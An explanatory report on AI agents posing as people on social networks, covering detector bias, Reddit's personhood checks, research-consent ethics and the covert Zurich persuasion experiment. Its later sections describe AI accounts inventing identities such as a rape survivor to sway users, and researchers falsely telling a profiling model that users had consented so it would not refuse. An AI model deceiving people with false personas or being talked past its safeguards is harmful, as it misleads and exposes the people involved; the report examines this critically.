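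AI text detectors wrongly flag some people's writing more often than others'. *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems* (Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on social media posts old enough that AI was very unlikely to have written them. It found considerable false positives, and the detectors flagged liberal political posts more often than conservative ones. Search Engine Journal cites Stanford researchers who found that some detectors wrongly flagged large amounts of writing by non-native English speakers, who could therefore have more trouble proving they are real.

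A false accusation is serious if someone loses an account because of it. PPC Land reports that a Reddit user described losing her Instagram account after the company mistook her for a bot. She sent video recordings of herself, which didn't help, and she found no human to appeal to. A detector's score or a few reports may justify a closer look, but a platform shouldn't close an account on that evidence alone.

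### Reddit asks for a person, not a name

Under Reddit's plan of March 2026, if an account's behaviour suggests automation, such as by posting very fast, Reddit may ask for confirmation that a person is behind it. It can restrict accounts that don't pass. Huffman promised that these checks would be rare and wouldn't apply to most users. He had set out the aim in 2025, after the outcry over covert AI accounts on the site. Social Media Today reported then that Reddit wanted to check whether its users were human without learning their names.

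Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods* describes the three methods that Reddit was considering:

- A passkey is a login credential kept on a phone, a computer or a security key. Its owner typically unlocks it with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. In Huffman's words, this shows only that "a human probably did something". One person could do it for forty accounts.
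- A biometric service checks somebody's body and then vouches that she is a distinct person. Huffman gave World ID as an example, and said that the internet needed services of this sort.
- A government ID service checks an official document. Huffman called this the least secure and least private choice, and Reddit would use it only where the law requires it, as in the United Kingdom and Australia.

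Reddit prefers outside services for these checks. Help Net Security reports that under Huffman's plan, Reddit wouldn't learn a user's real identity, and the outside service wouldn't learn the user's username or activity on Reddit.

One weakness of the plan is how Reddit would choose whom to check. Reddit wants to use informal accusations in comments as one of its signals, so people could call someone a bot to have her checked because they dislike her opinions. PPC Land notes that Huffman's post described no specific safeguards against this. Reddit could reduce the danger by ignoring reports from accounts that often report real people as bots, much as La Gatta and colleagues weighted their reports.

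### What 100,000 removals a day leaves unknown

Huffman also said that Reddit removes about 100,000 accounts a day on average. PPC Land calls them bot accounts, while Help Net Security refers only to "accounts" and also mentions spam. The removals are long-standing, so the figure isn't evidence of a sudden rise in bots or a new crackdown.

The number of removals doesn't show how many covert accounts remain. The daily count could be the same whether Reddit catches nearly all of them or a tenth of them. It also doesn't show how many people Reddit removed by mistake, or how many operators are involved, since someone who loses an account may open another. Reddit often removes accounts before anyone sees their posts, so the count may be mostly crude spam and include few agents that hold conversations.

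More useful figures would come from carefully investigating a random sample of the accounts that Reddit left alone, and from calculating the share of removals that it reversed on appeal. Investigators would still miss any agents in the sample that they couldn't recognise.

### Bots at Digg

Digg, a site where users vote on links, shows how much damage undetected bots can do. It relaunched with an open beta on 14 January 2026 and shut down two months later. TechSpot reports that spammers arrived soon after the launch, hoping to exploit the site's old reputation. According to Global Dating Insights, Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts, built its own tools and hired outside firms, but couldn't stop the bots. Votes decided which links people saw, so bots could damage the site just by voting.

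Reuters' *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026) reports that Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, blamed the closure on both bots and the site's failure to find a place in the market beside established networks. The company had an interest in stressing bots, which it called an internet-wide problem. Still, a new site is especially exposed to them because it has few real votes to outweigh the false ones and little account history to check.

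### How to prove personhood without giving a name

Digg needed to know that a thousand votes came from a thousand people, which a passkey can't show. A proof of personhood is a credential meant to show that its holder is a distinct human being, and it can do this without revealing who that person is. World ID broadly follows the method below.

1. Joan goes once to an issuer, which checks that she is a living person and hasn't enrolled before. World ID does this with a device called the Orb, which photographs people's eyes. Another issuer might look at passports.
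2. Her phone creates a long random secret, *s*, and never shares it. From the secret, it calculates a code, *H*(*s*). The function *H* is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, so nobody can work out *s* from the code. The issuer adds the code to a list of enrolled people.
3. When Reddit asks for proof, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a mathematical demonstration that the phone holds the secret behind one of the codes on the list, without any clue as to which one.
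4. The phone also sends a second code, *H*(*s*, "Reddit"), and proves that it comes from the same secret. Joan's phone will produce this code every time she deals with Reddit, so she can't pass as two people there. On another network it produces a different code, and the two companies can't match them.
5. Reddit checks the proof, looks up whether it has seen the second code before, and lets the account through.

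Reddit now knows that an enrolled person approved the account. It doesn't know that she is Joan, and the issuer doesn't know that she has a Reddit account. She could still reveal her identity through what she posts or the IP address she connects from.

The site can allow more than one account per person by adding a number to the calculation. With *H*(*s*, "Reddit", 1), *H*(*s*, "Reddit", 2) and *H*(*s*, "Reddit", 3), Joan could have up to three accounts, which Reddit couldn't connect through the credential.

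### Where the proof fails

People can lend or sell their credentials. Someone short of money might enrol and hand over the phone, or approve requests whenever the buyer sends them. In 2023 World ID's developers acknowledged that some people had been paid to sign up and pass on their credentials. The system is still useful because a buyer has to pay someone for each false account. That could be too expensive for a spammer who needs 100,000 accounts, but it would hardly matter to a political campaign that needs forty.

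The system also excludes people who have no suitable phone, live far from an enrolment centre, lack papers or have an eye condition that prevents a scan. Others reasonably refuse to give a company images of their eyes. Unlike a password, an iris can't be changed if its data is stolen, and even an issuer that deletes the images has to keep some data derived from them to recognise a second enrolment. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered the project to stop collecting such data. The issuer also needs watching because it could add invented people to its own list.

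A person can pass any version of the check and then hand the account back to an agent like Muse, because the check can't show who writes the posts afterwards. Reddit could ask for new proof more often, but that would mostly annoy people, and an agent could prompt its owner to tap the phone each time. Proof of personhood is therefore a poor way to detect whether software is using an account, though it is good for limiting how many accounts one person controls.

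### Is the loss of anonymity worth it?

A ferry worker who exposes faulty lifeboats has more to lose from a personhood check than most users. A good proof of personhood wouldn't reveal her name, but she has to trust that the phone, the issuer and Reddit all work as promised, and she can't inspect any of them. If she doubts any of them, she may keep quiet. Some Reddit users told Huffman that they would leave if he made ID checks compulsory, whatever the technical protections.

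Even if the check itself reveals nothing, other changes can add to the loss of privacy. In October, Huffman announced that people would have to log in for most of Reddit, partly to stop companies from copying its data. According to *Reddit Will Force Users to Log In Soon* (McKay, 2026), he repeated that Reddit doesn't need real names. But even a nameless account is less private than no account if it records what its owner reads, and Reddit targets ads according to the communities where people spend time. It also shares targeting data with partners unless users opt out.

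Verification adds the most trust where the number of accounts matters, as in a vote on the harbour fees or a ranking like Digg's. A limit on accounts per person prevents one resident from posing as forty, and it seems worth some inconvenience. Readers gain much less in an ordinary discussion, because a person can pass the check and then let an agent write the posts. Reddit is right not to check everyone. It should also offer a choice of methods, let people appeal to a human, and let unverified accounts keep posting while limiting their votes. Requiring government ID would put anonymous users at the greatest risk.

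### Does an account without a label look human?

Reddit now asks users to assume that an account belongs to a person unless it has an App label. Huffman told them, "If you see that label, you know you're interacting with a machine". But an account without the label may be an agent that Reddit hasn't found.

A missing label is still some evidence that an account is human. If 200 of 1,000 accounts are automated, the share Ng estimates for X, and 150 of those 200 carry a label, then the 850 unlabelled accounts include 50 bots, or about 6%. Readers would be right to trust an unlabelled account more than they did before labelling. But the operators of those 50 bots didn't disclose them, and some will have had a reason to hide. Those operators will more easily fool readers who stop checking because most unlabelled accounts are human.

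Experiments suggest that people take a missing label as a sign of authenticity, at least for images. In *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which reports two experiments with 11,044 people, labelling some content made unlabelled content seem more authentic. In Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiment, the increase was small and statistically significant only for genuine photographs, where the extra trust was deserved. The estimated increase for unlabelled AI images was about half as large and could have been due to chance. In *It Works When It Works*, seeing labels made people trust unlabelled images more but also made them more sceptical in general, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

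None of these experiments tested labels on accounts. The effect could be stronger for accounts, because a reader may deal with the same one for months and come to think of its owner as a friend. Explaining the labelling system to readers may not prevent the mistake. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* cites a study of warnings on false news in which items without a warning gained credibility even after participants had learned how the labelling worked.

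A platform could also mark verified people, so that a missing label would mean only that nobody had checked. In the same research on false news, a "verified" mark removed the undeserved trust in unmarked items. But on a social network, such a mark would make the unverified whistleblower look suspicious and lend credibility to any agent that a verified person let into her account. "A person passed a check in March" would be a more accurate mark than "human". Automation labels need similarly precise wording, and a platform should state beside them that it doesn't find every automated account.

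## Whose consent is needed when an agent posts in public?

Nobody needs permission to post on a public network or to answer a stranger there. A man who posts that his dog is missing expects strangers to reply, and he can ignore or block any he dislikes.

Someone who posts in public is inviting replies from people, and if an agent hides what it is, he can't decide whether he wants to talk to software. A person also gives up her own time for each reply, so she won't write to five hundred strangers, but an agent can do that with almost no effort from its operator. Disclosure addresses the deception but not the volume, which is why X's opt-in rule for replies also applies to labelled bots.

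Consent matters more when the user is being studied. Suppose a user's post gets a reply from Harbour Study Bot, which is curt with every second person. Unlike a curt neighbour, the bot is curt so that researchers can record what the user does next. The reply depends on what the researchers want to learn, so they need the user's informed consent or a strong reason for doing without it.

### Why public posts and platform terms aren't consent

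American research ethics rests on the Belmont Report, which a federal commission wrote in the 1970s. Trott, in *Informed consent is central to research ethics*, explains the report's three requirements for consent. Researchers must give people the relevant information, people must be able to understand it, and nobody may put undue pressure on them to agree. Someone who posts in public has accepted that strangers may read and answer her, but she can't have agreed to an experiment she hasn't been told about.

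Accepting a platform's terms does little to establish consent to research. Under US federal rules, researchers must tell people the study's purpose, duration, procedures and foreseeable risks, and whom to contact. They must also say that people can refuse or stop without penalty. A network's terms can't describe an experiment that nobody had designed when the user signed up, and users usually can't reject the terms without leaving the network.

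Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, agree that using a platform isn't meaningful agreement to take part in research, but they also write that terms and privacy policies provide "a foundational level of consent" for online studies. That is defensible only if it means terms may permit some uses of data. A user who lets researchers analyse her posts hasn't thereby agreed to let them change what she sees and record how she reacts.

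People can consent without being told everything in advance. Trott gives the example of a Turing test, in which participants try to tell a machine from a human. They can agree to take part without knowing which one they will get.

### Facebook's experiment on 689,003 people

The best-known dispute over consent on a social network concerned a Facebook experiment that involved no bots. For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed the selection of friends' posts it showed some users, to test whether emotions spread between people who aren't in direct contact. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014), by Adam Kramer of Facebook and Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who were both at Cornell University during the study, reported the results.

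Facebook's News Feed already left out many posts, because friends write more than a user can read. During the experiment, software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. It then hid some positive posts from one group of users and some negative posts from another. Each time a user's feed loaded, each post of the targeted type had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user's ID number. The hidden posts remained on the friends' own pages.

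Each group had its own control group, for which Facebook hid posts at random. One control group wouldn't have been enough because 46.8% of posts contained positive words and 22.4% contained negative ones, so hiding a tenth of the positive posts removed about twice as many posts from the feed as hiding a tenth of the negative ones.

The researchers then counted emotional words in what the users wrote. People who saw fewer positive posts used about 1 fewer positive word and 0.4 more negative words per thousand. Those who saw fewer negative posts used 0.7 fewer negative words and 0.6 more positive words per thousand. These effects are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.02 standard deviations. Word counts also may not reflect how people feel. Someone whose friends seemed less cheerful may have felt the same as usual but kept her good news to herself.

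A tiny average effect doesn't prove that nobody suffered. The only selection criterion the researchers reported was viewing Facebook in English, so the sample probably included people with depression. The researchers also argued that even the smallest effect mattered, since across Facebook it would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. That makes it hard to defend the study's ethics by calling the effect negligible.

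According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics of Facebook's experiment objected mainly that users had agreed only to the company's standard terms and that no outsider had properly reviewed the ethics. The paper reporting the experiment treated agreement to Facebook's data policy as informed consent. It also said that software counted the words in users' posts, so no researcher read them. This protected users' privacy, but it didn't address the complaint that Facebook had tried to alter their moods.

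Cornell's ethics committee had decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes. According to Retraction Watch, Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for the journal, recalled that the researchers had described Cornell's approval as covering a "pre-existing dataset". Yet the paper credits all three authors with designing the research. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma (2014), wrote that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the federal rules. He was still concerned that the company might not have fully respected the principles of consent and opting out. The journal did not retract the paper.

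### When does a user become a research subject?

The Common Rule, which didn't bind Facebook, applies to research that US federal agencies conduct or support. The current version, the 2018 Common Rule, comes from a major revision published in January 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). The full text is in the US health department's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018).

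These rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A living person becomes a human subject if an investigator obtains information about her through an intervention or interaction and then uses it. Manipulating her surroundings for research counts as an intervention, and communicating with her counts as an interaction. She is also a subject if the investigator uses identifiable private information about her, such as a medical record.

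Researchers who only download public posts will therefore often have no human subjects in this sense, because they don't intervene and the posts aren't private. Harbour Study Bot does have subjects, because its curt replies are an intervention even though anyone can read them. Facebook's experiment would also have met the definition, because hiding posts changed what people saw.

The definition leaves out some of the people a study affects. A woman who reads one of the bot's curt replies to somebody else may find it upsetting, but if the researchers record nothing about her, she isn't a subject, so the committee's duty to minimise risks to subjects doesn't formally cover her.

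A covert agent can't qualify for the exemption that covers brief, harmless interventions with adults. Under that exemption, the researchers must have no reason to think people will find the intervention offensive or embarrassing, and the adults must agree to take part in advance. If the researchers plan to deceive them, the adults must also agree to being misled or kept unaware. The operator of a covert agent must therefore ask an ethics committee, which American universities call an institutional review board, for a waiver of consent.

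### The conditions for a waiver

A committee may waive consent only if it finds and records that the study meets all five conditions in the Common Rule. Sen and colleagues list four because they use the older version of the rule.

**Minimal risk.** The likely harm or discomfort must be no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. Rudeness is common online, so a committee might accept the curt replies. But daily life differs from person to person, and a curt reply that only irritates a commuter could distress a woman asking whether her husband's boat got back. *Public Attitudes Towards Social Media Field Experiments* (Straub, Burton and colleagues, 2024) warns against assuming that all users experience risk alike. Good intentions don't establish minimal risk either. The paper cites an experiment in which public fact-checks, posted in reply to users who weren't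 debriefed, increased toxicity and the sharing of misinformation.

**Impracticability.** The researchers must show that they couldn't practicably carry out the study without the waiver. Extra cost or slower recruitment shouldn't be enough. One weakness is that the condition applies to "the research" as proposed, so a researcher can define her question so narrowly that only a covert experiment will answer it.

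Committees should therefore also ask whether another method would teach us nearly as much. For example, researchers have studied emotional contagion without altering what users saw. In *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), including Kramer, used rain as a natural experiment. Rainfall changed the emotional content of people's Facebook posts, and of posts by their friends in cities where it wasn't raining. In *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, Ferrara and Yang (2015) observed a random sample of Twitter users for a week and compared them with a statistical model that allowed for some other explanations.

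Neither method controls for other causes as well as random assignment does. Sen and colleagues accept that a live experiment may be justified if the alternatives can't match its validity, scale or realism, but they want researchers to document what they considered. Trott adds that the difficulty of running a realistic study with consent doesn't justify running one without it.

If the study uses identifiable private information, the researchers must show that they couldn't practicably use it in an anonymous form. This requirement rarely matters for public posts, but it would matter if Harbour Study Bot kept private messages about hospital visits under people's usernames when random codes would be enough.

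The waiver must not adversely affect subjects' **rights and welfare**. This condition is separate from minimal risk, because researchers can violate people's rights without harming them. A committee that treats the condition as met whenever the risk is low has overlooked those rights. If people have a right to know whether they are talking to software, a covert agent violates it even when the conversation is pleasant.

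Whenever appropriate, the researchers must give people further relevant information after they take part. This is the rule's debriefing provision, but "whenever appropriate" leaves the committee a lot of discretion.

To approve a study that meets these conditions, the committee must also find its risks reasonable in relation to its benefits and the importance of the knowledge. The committee should not count the long-range effects of applying that knowledge as a risk. For example, if a study reveals how an agent can talk residents out of opposing higher harbour fees, the committee should disregard the danger that the harbour authority will copy the method. The Common Rule doesn't say who else must consider that danger.

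Instead of waiving consent entirely, the committee can let researchers withhold some details but still ask people whether they want to take part. This option suits studies that recruit consenting users.

### Companies and hobbyists

A commuter's protection depends largely on who runs the experiment. A federally funded university generally needs a committee's approval to have Harbour Study Bot reply curtly to every second person, while a ferry company that pays for the same test itself generally doesn't. Straub and colleagues note that private companies run online experiments constantly, often with even less ethical oversight than academics have.

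The Common Rule doesn't apply to Joan either. If she makes Saltmouth Boats Bot friendly on odd days and brisk on even ones to see which gets more followers, she probably isn't doing research as the rule defines it, because she only wants to improve her own account. Even if she published her results as a discovery about people, the rule wouldn't apply, because no federal agency conducts or supports her work.

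There are practical reasons not to make Joan go through a review committee. Shops test signs and writers test headlines, and reviewing every such test would take more effort than most are worth. But the commuter who gets the curt treatment has the same interests no matter who runs the test. An operator the rules don't cover should still ask whether people would object if they knew about the test, and should get their consent for anything that could deceive or upset them.

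Journals can extend the rules a little. Verma's journal requires its authors to follow the Common Rule even where the law doesn't. But the Facebook paper shows that this achieves little if a journal accepts data that a company has already collected without consent.

### Bots as confederates

Psychologists used confederates long before social networks existed. A confederate poses as an ordinary participant or passer-by but follows the researcher's script. In one field experiment, Stanley Milgram had confederates stand on a pavement and look up at a tall building, and passers-by looked up too.

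Krafft, Macy and Pentland (2016), in *Bots as Virtual Confederates*, proposed using bots as confederates in experiments. Researchers can randomly vary a single action, such as an upvote, or an attribute, such as the gender on a bot's profile. They can also vary a bot's general behavior or fill a whole discussion with bots. Bots are cheaper than trained actors and follow their scripts more exactly.

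Krafft and colleagues admit that consent is difficult to get. Anyone may see a public post, so researchers can't choose who takes part, and privately messaging everyone to ask permission might intrude more than the experiment. This is a fair point about a bot that upvotes a random post, but it is much weaker for an agent that draws someone into a long argument, because reading a short request would take little time compared with the argument.

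Academic fields also disagree about deception. Psychologists allow it if the benefits justify it and they tell participants afterwards. Economists generally forbid it, mainly because participants who expect to be deceived may behave differently in later experiments. Krafft and colleagues cite a survey of their own field, the study of how people work together through computers, in which 22% of researchers thought informed consent was always necessary.

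Krafft and colleagues suggest that bots should behave in ordinary ways and appear only where bots are already present. They also say researchers should try to prevent harm, for example by filtering offensive content or having a person supervise sensitive interventions, and should evaluate each site and study separately. They believe this would probably satisfy an ethics committee but concede that it falls short of the strictest reading of the Belmont Report.

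The advice about ordinary behaviour becomes easier to satisfy as covert bots become more common, because a covert experiment then adds less to what people already encounter. Yet users also have more reason to complain as these bots spread. Krafft and colleagues mention a stricter version, which would allow bots only where people actually know about them. That is better, but people who know that some accounts are bots haven't thereby agreed to an experiment.

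A committee can't read in advance everything that an autonomous agent running on a language model will write, as it can with a simple bot that has only four possible messages. The Common Rule requires researchers to report proposed changes to an approved study before making them. An agent that can revise its own instructions, as Void can with its administrator's approval, could alter the study without anyone asking the committee.

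### Comparing bot studies with vaccine trials

In a medical challenge study, doctors deliberately expose healthy volunteers to a disease, often to test a vaccine. Sen and colleagues use the term "social challenge studies" for research that deliberately introduces risks such as deception, loss of privacy or disruption of a group. Their examples include showing people conspiracy theories and releasing bots on social networks.

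The comparison helps researchers consider the "dose" people receive. Weeks of emotionally charged lies are a larger dose than one mildly false statement, so researchers should limit how often, how intensely and for how long they expose anyone. Even a survey can have an effect. Sen and colleagues cite an experiment in which asking people about conspiracy theories increased belief in them by 3%. The increase mostly disappeared when the survey offered an alternative explanation beside each theory.

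Under the framework, researchers should also justify the study scientifically, consider alternatives, protect third parties and watch for harm while the study runs. Its decision tree starts with individual consent. If that isn't feasible, researchers consider permission from a group, a public notice or a waiver from an ethics committee.

But the comparison with medicine fails on screening and consent. Doctors may infect a volunteer largely because they have checked her health and she has agreed to the risk. A covert agent's operator doesn't know whether a reader is a child or recently bereaved, and the reader hasn't agreed to take part and can't withdraw from a study she hasn't heard of. The medical model therefore supports experiments with volunteers more strongly than it supports the waivers that Sen and colleagues allow. They acknowledge that nobody has worked out who counts as a "healthy"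 participant online, or how the harm varies with the dose.

### What moderators can agree to

Community consent is permission from a group's moderator or from the group as a whole. Suppose Nuala moderates a Saltmouth forum with 2,000 members, and the university asks whether it may test its bot there. She can speak for the group about the forum's rules, which topics are sensitive, how much trouble the bot would cause the volunteers who handle complaints, and whether the experiment would damage the trust that makes members willing to talk.

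Nuala can't consent on a commuter's behalf to the bot being rude to her or saving what she writes about her illness, because the commuter joined a forum about Saltmouth and never appointed Nuala to make such decisions. A vote of all the members would give the study more legitimacy, but if 1,500 voted in favour, they still couldn't consent for the 500 who voted against.

If Nuala says no, however, the university should stay away, because it would be breaking the group's rules and using a space that she and others maintain. This is why it mattered that the moderators of the Reddit forum in the Zurich experiment, as Trott reports, would have declined if the researchers had asked. Community consent is therefore usually necessary, but researchers should also have individual consent or a properly granted waiver.

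Sen and colleagues take nearly the same view. They recommend seeking approval from a platform or its moderators when researchers can't get individual consent, but write that this consultation shouldn't replace individual consent. If a representative agrees for a group, members should still be able to opt out. They also admit that it can be hard to say who belongs to a community. Nuala may know the fifty people who post every week but have no idea what the majority who stay silent would accept.

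### When one person's consent exposes others

Even when one person consents to data collection, the data can include other people who haven't. If a commuter lets the university copy her conversations, the copies will include her sister's replies. Sen and colleagues, drawing on work by Lovato and others, describe this as a conflict between individual consent and network data, which describes relationships.

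A few volunteers can expose many people who haven't volunteered. Suppose 1% of a network's users, spread at random, let researchers copy their conversations, and each user talks with 100 others. The chance that none of a person's contacts has volunteered is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the researchers would hold some words from roughly 63% of the people who hadn't volunteered. On a real network the share would probably be lower, since volunteers often know one another, but it could still be far above 1%.

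Treatments can spread, just as data can. If Facebook's experiment changed how people wrote, their friends read the altered posts, so it could have affected more people than the 689,003 users in the study. Coviello and colleagues' results suggest that some of the effect would have spread beyond those friends.

In a small, closed group, researchers can ask members both to share their own information and to let others share information about them. On an open network, researchers can delete the words of people who haven't volunteered before storing a conversation, or keep only a count of replies. This limits what they learn, but a volunteer has no authority to give away someone else's messages, such as her sister's.

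### What debriefing can repair

After the study, the university could tell the commuter that Harbour Study Bot had been curt on purpose and explain why. She would then know she had done nothing to deserve it. She could ask questions, have her data removed, and complain to the committee. If the bot had told her something false, the researchers could correct it.

Debriefing a participant can't turn her earlier ignorance into consent. She has already spent the time and had the unpleasant exchange, and she may now be angry about the experiment too. Deleting her data won't undo that. A promise to debrief is therefore a poor reason for approving a study that people would have refused to join.

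It also works only if researchers can reach the people concerned. Suppose the bot answers 400 people in discussions that another 6,000 read. The university may be able to write to the 400, though some will have closed their accounts and others will mistake the message for spam. It probably has no list of the 6,000 readers. X's limits on unsolicited messages may also prevent the bot from sending the explanation.

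Krafft and colleagues suggest announcing the deception on the bot's profile when the experiment ends. This takes almost no effort and researchers should do it, but it will miss anyone who never returns to the profile. A notice under each of the bot's posts would reach more of the people affected, as would an announcement from the moderators. Both should identify the account and the dates, because a notice that only said "some accounts here were part of a study" would make members suspect every stranger they had talked to. Facebook had a much easier task in its 2012 experiment, since it could have put a notice in the feed of every user it had selected, but the paper on that experiment doesn't mention one.

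Debriefing seems uncommon, though the evidence is thin. Straub and colleagues cite another paper's finding that fewer than 30% of papers mention any debriefing, and warn that such figures are hard to obtain. Some researchers may have debriefed people without reporting it, and others may have mentioned debriefing only to explain why they didn't debrief anyone.

Sen and colleagues accept that a committee may excuse researchers from debriefing when learning the truth would hurt participants and the study carries little risk. But if researchers can't say before they start how they will reach and debrief the people they deceive, the committee should count that against the waiver, because those people will have no later chance to object, correct a false belief or take back their data.

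## What happened in the undisclosed experiments on Reddit?

Two research teams ran covert accounts on Reddit between November 2024 and January 2026. A team linked to the University of Zurich had AI argue with people in a debate forum, sometimes posing as an invented rape survivor or trauma counsellor. A team led from the London School of Economics (LSE) sent strangers small awards with a friendly message. Neither team asked the people involved for consent.

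### How the Zurich accounts worked

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta". These deltas give researchers a public record of when people say they were persuaded, which is hard to find elsewhere. Every direct reply to a post must challenge some part of the opinion, and the forum's rules ban AI-generated comments.

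The Zurich team explained their aims in *Can AI Change Your View?*, an extended abstract that they circulated anonymously. Earlier experiments had found AI persuasive, but many relied on paid participants who knew that researchers were observing them. The team wanted the setting and behaviour in their experiment to match real life more closely, a quality called ecological validity. They ran the experiment on new posts on the forum from November 2024 to March 2025.

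1. A model filtered out posts that nobody could answer without knowing about events after December 2023, because some of the models had no later information.
2. The software assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions, balancing them for topic and readability. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received a guess at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. In the community-aligned condition, the reply came from a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained further on comments that had earned deltas.
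3. For the personalised condition, another model made these guesses from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
4. The models wrote 16 drafts. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 shared the work in the generic and personalised conditions.
5. A model acting as judge compared the drafts in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, until one was left.
6. An account posted the winner after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes and never less than 10, so that the reply didn't arrive implausibly fast.

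A researcher reviewed the comments to keep out anything harmful, so the accounts were less autonomous than Void, which replies without human approval. The accounts were still covert, and the review makes it harder to blame the software for what they posted.

### The invented identities

404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes several of the comments. Under a post about sexual violence against men, one account claimed to be a survivor of statutory rape and said a 22-year-old woman had targeted him when he was 15. Another, writing "as a Black man", criticised the Black Lives Matter movement. A third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

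The researchers described the profiling in their abstract but didn't mention these identities. They may not have asked for the identities, since models readily make up experiences when they write as a person. But the researchers said that one of them read and approved each comment. The software wrote 16 drafts for every post, so the reviewer could have rejected a false life story and looked for a draft without one.

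The researchers also lied to the model that did the profiling. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces their instructions, which told the model that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data" and that it therefore needn't worry about ethics or privacy. The researchers presumably wrote this to stop the model from refusing. If so, they knew that the lack of consent would have triggered a safeguard, and they bypassed it even though it might have protected the people they were profiling.

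Reddit later allowed the forum's moderators to release an archive of the comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of them, written by 33 accounts. They used a language model to label each comment for claims about identity, appeals to authority and cues that encourage mental shortcuts. The account claimed an identity, such as a nationality, a profession or a past trauma, in 42.9% of the comments, and appealed to direct personal experience in 64.7%. A language model has no such identity or experience, so if the labels are even roughly right, false testimony was routine and went far beyond the few comments that made the news.

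Some of the other figures are less informative. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 93.3% of the comments disagreed with the poster or corrected something, but the forum requires that of every direct reply. They also report that 46.1% targeted somebody's identity, but their examples include a mention of teenagers in a discussion of why teenagers seek mental health diagnoses, so the figure probably overstates how often the accounts targeted the person they were answering. The most common shortcut was using vivid cases as evidence that something happens often, which the model identified in 43.8% of the comments.

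Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that the accounts relied on authority and disagreement far more than people on the forum do. However, they took the human figures from earlier studies and say that a comparison with human comments in the same discussions is still needed. The archive also doesn't identify the experimental condition behind each comment, and they didn't test whether comments with these features earned more deltas. Their analysis is good evidence of how the accounts tried to persuade people, but it doesn't show which methods worked.

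### Why 18% against 3% isn't a fair comparison

The accounts had replied to 1,061 posts when the researchers wrote their abstract. The researchers left out posts that had since disappeared and analysed the remaining 478. Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and community-aligned ones 9%, compared with a human baseline of about 3%. The personalised replies ranked in the 99th percentile of individual users and the 98th percentile of experts, meaning users who had already earned at least 30 deltas.

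These are striking numbers, but several things weaken the comparison with people.

The analysis excludes more than half of the posts, 583 of 1,061, because they were deleted. If posters who were unmoved or annoyed deleted their posts more often, the 478 that remained came from unusually persuadable people. If the groups were equal in size, the reported rates imply about 70 deltas. Had none of the deleted posts produced a delta, the overall rate would fall from about 15% to between 6% and 7%. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7%, though that count may include several comments to the same person. Both figures are more than twice the human baseline, so deletions alone probably don't explain the AI comments' lead.

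Part of the AI accounts' lead could also come from how the human success rate was calculated. The 3% is a share of all direct human replies, so posts with many replies dominate it. Suppose that one post gets 5 human replies and another gets 95, and each poster awards one delta. The human success rate is then 2%. But a reply picked at random had a 20% chance of a delta under the first post and about a 1% chance under the second, so a person who left one typical reply under each could expect a rate of about 10.5%. The AI accounts mostly left one comment per discussion, like the person in this example. The ranking against individual users is less affected, but people choose which posts to answer and may prefer the busy ones.

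The people in the baseline also weren't trying especially hard. Some probably dashed off a single sentence, while each AI reply had been chosen from 16 candidates. The researchers did make some allowances for the humans. They credited a human reply with any delta awarded in the conversation that followed it, and found that the AI's speed didn't explain its success.

Finally, a delta, which a poster awards to a comment that changed their view, may not reflect a lasting change of mind. Posters award deltas publicly and may do so out of politeness. Nobody asked them a month later what they believed, and some of them may have been bots.

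Random assignment allows a rigorous comparison only between the three AI methods. The most intrusive method, which searched people's histories to personalise replies, did better than generic replies by 1.2 percentage points, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had no condition in which the AI disclosed that it was an AI, or in which it was barred from inventing experiences, so they can't say how much of the persuasion came from the arguments and how much from the lies.

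Later experiments provide better evidence on some of this. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers, world championship debaters and others, who could earn bonuses of £1,000. The AI was reliably more persuasive over 18,978 conversations. Its advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster, because coached experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. So the Zurich team were probably right that AI can argue better than most people, but their own experiment was weak evidence for it.

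It is much less clear whether covert accounts could swing public opinion, as the Zurich team warned. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) gave some of 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants by 0.36, about ten times as much. Kalla's participants knew they were using a chatbot, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of a false human identity. But it suggests that success in persuading people who want a debate, like those on r/ChangeMyView, is a poor guide to the effect on people who came for something else.

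### Advice that nobody had to follow

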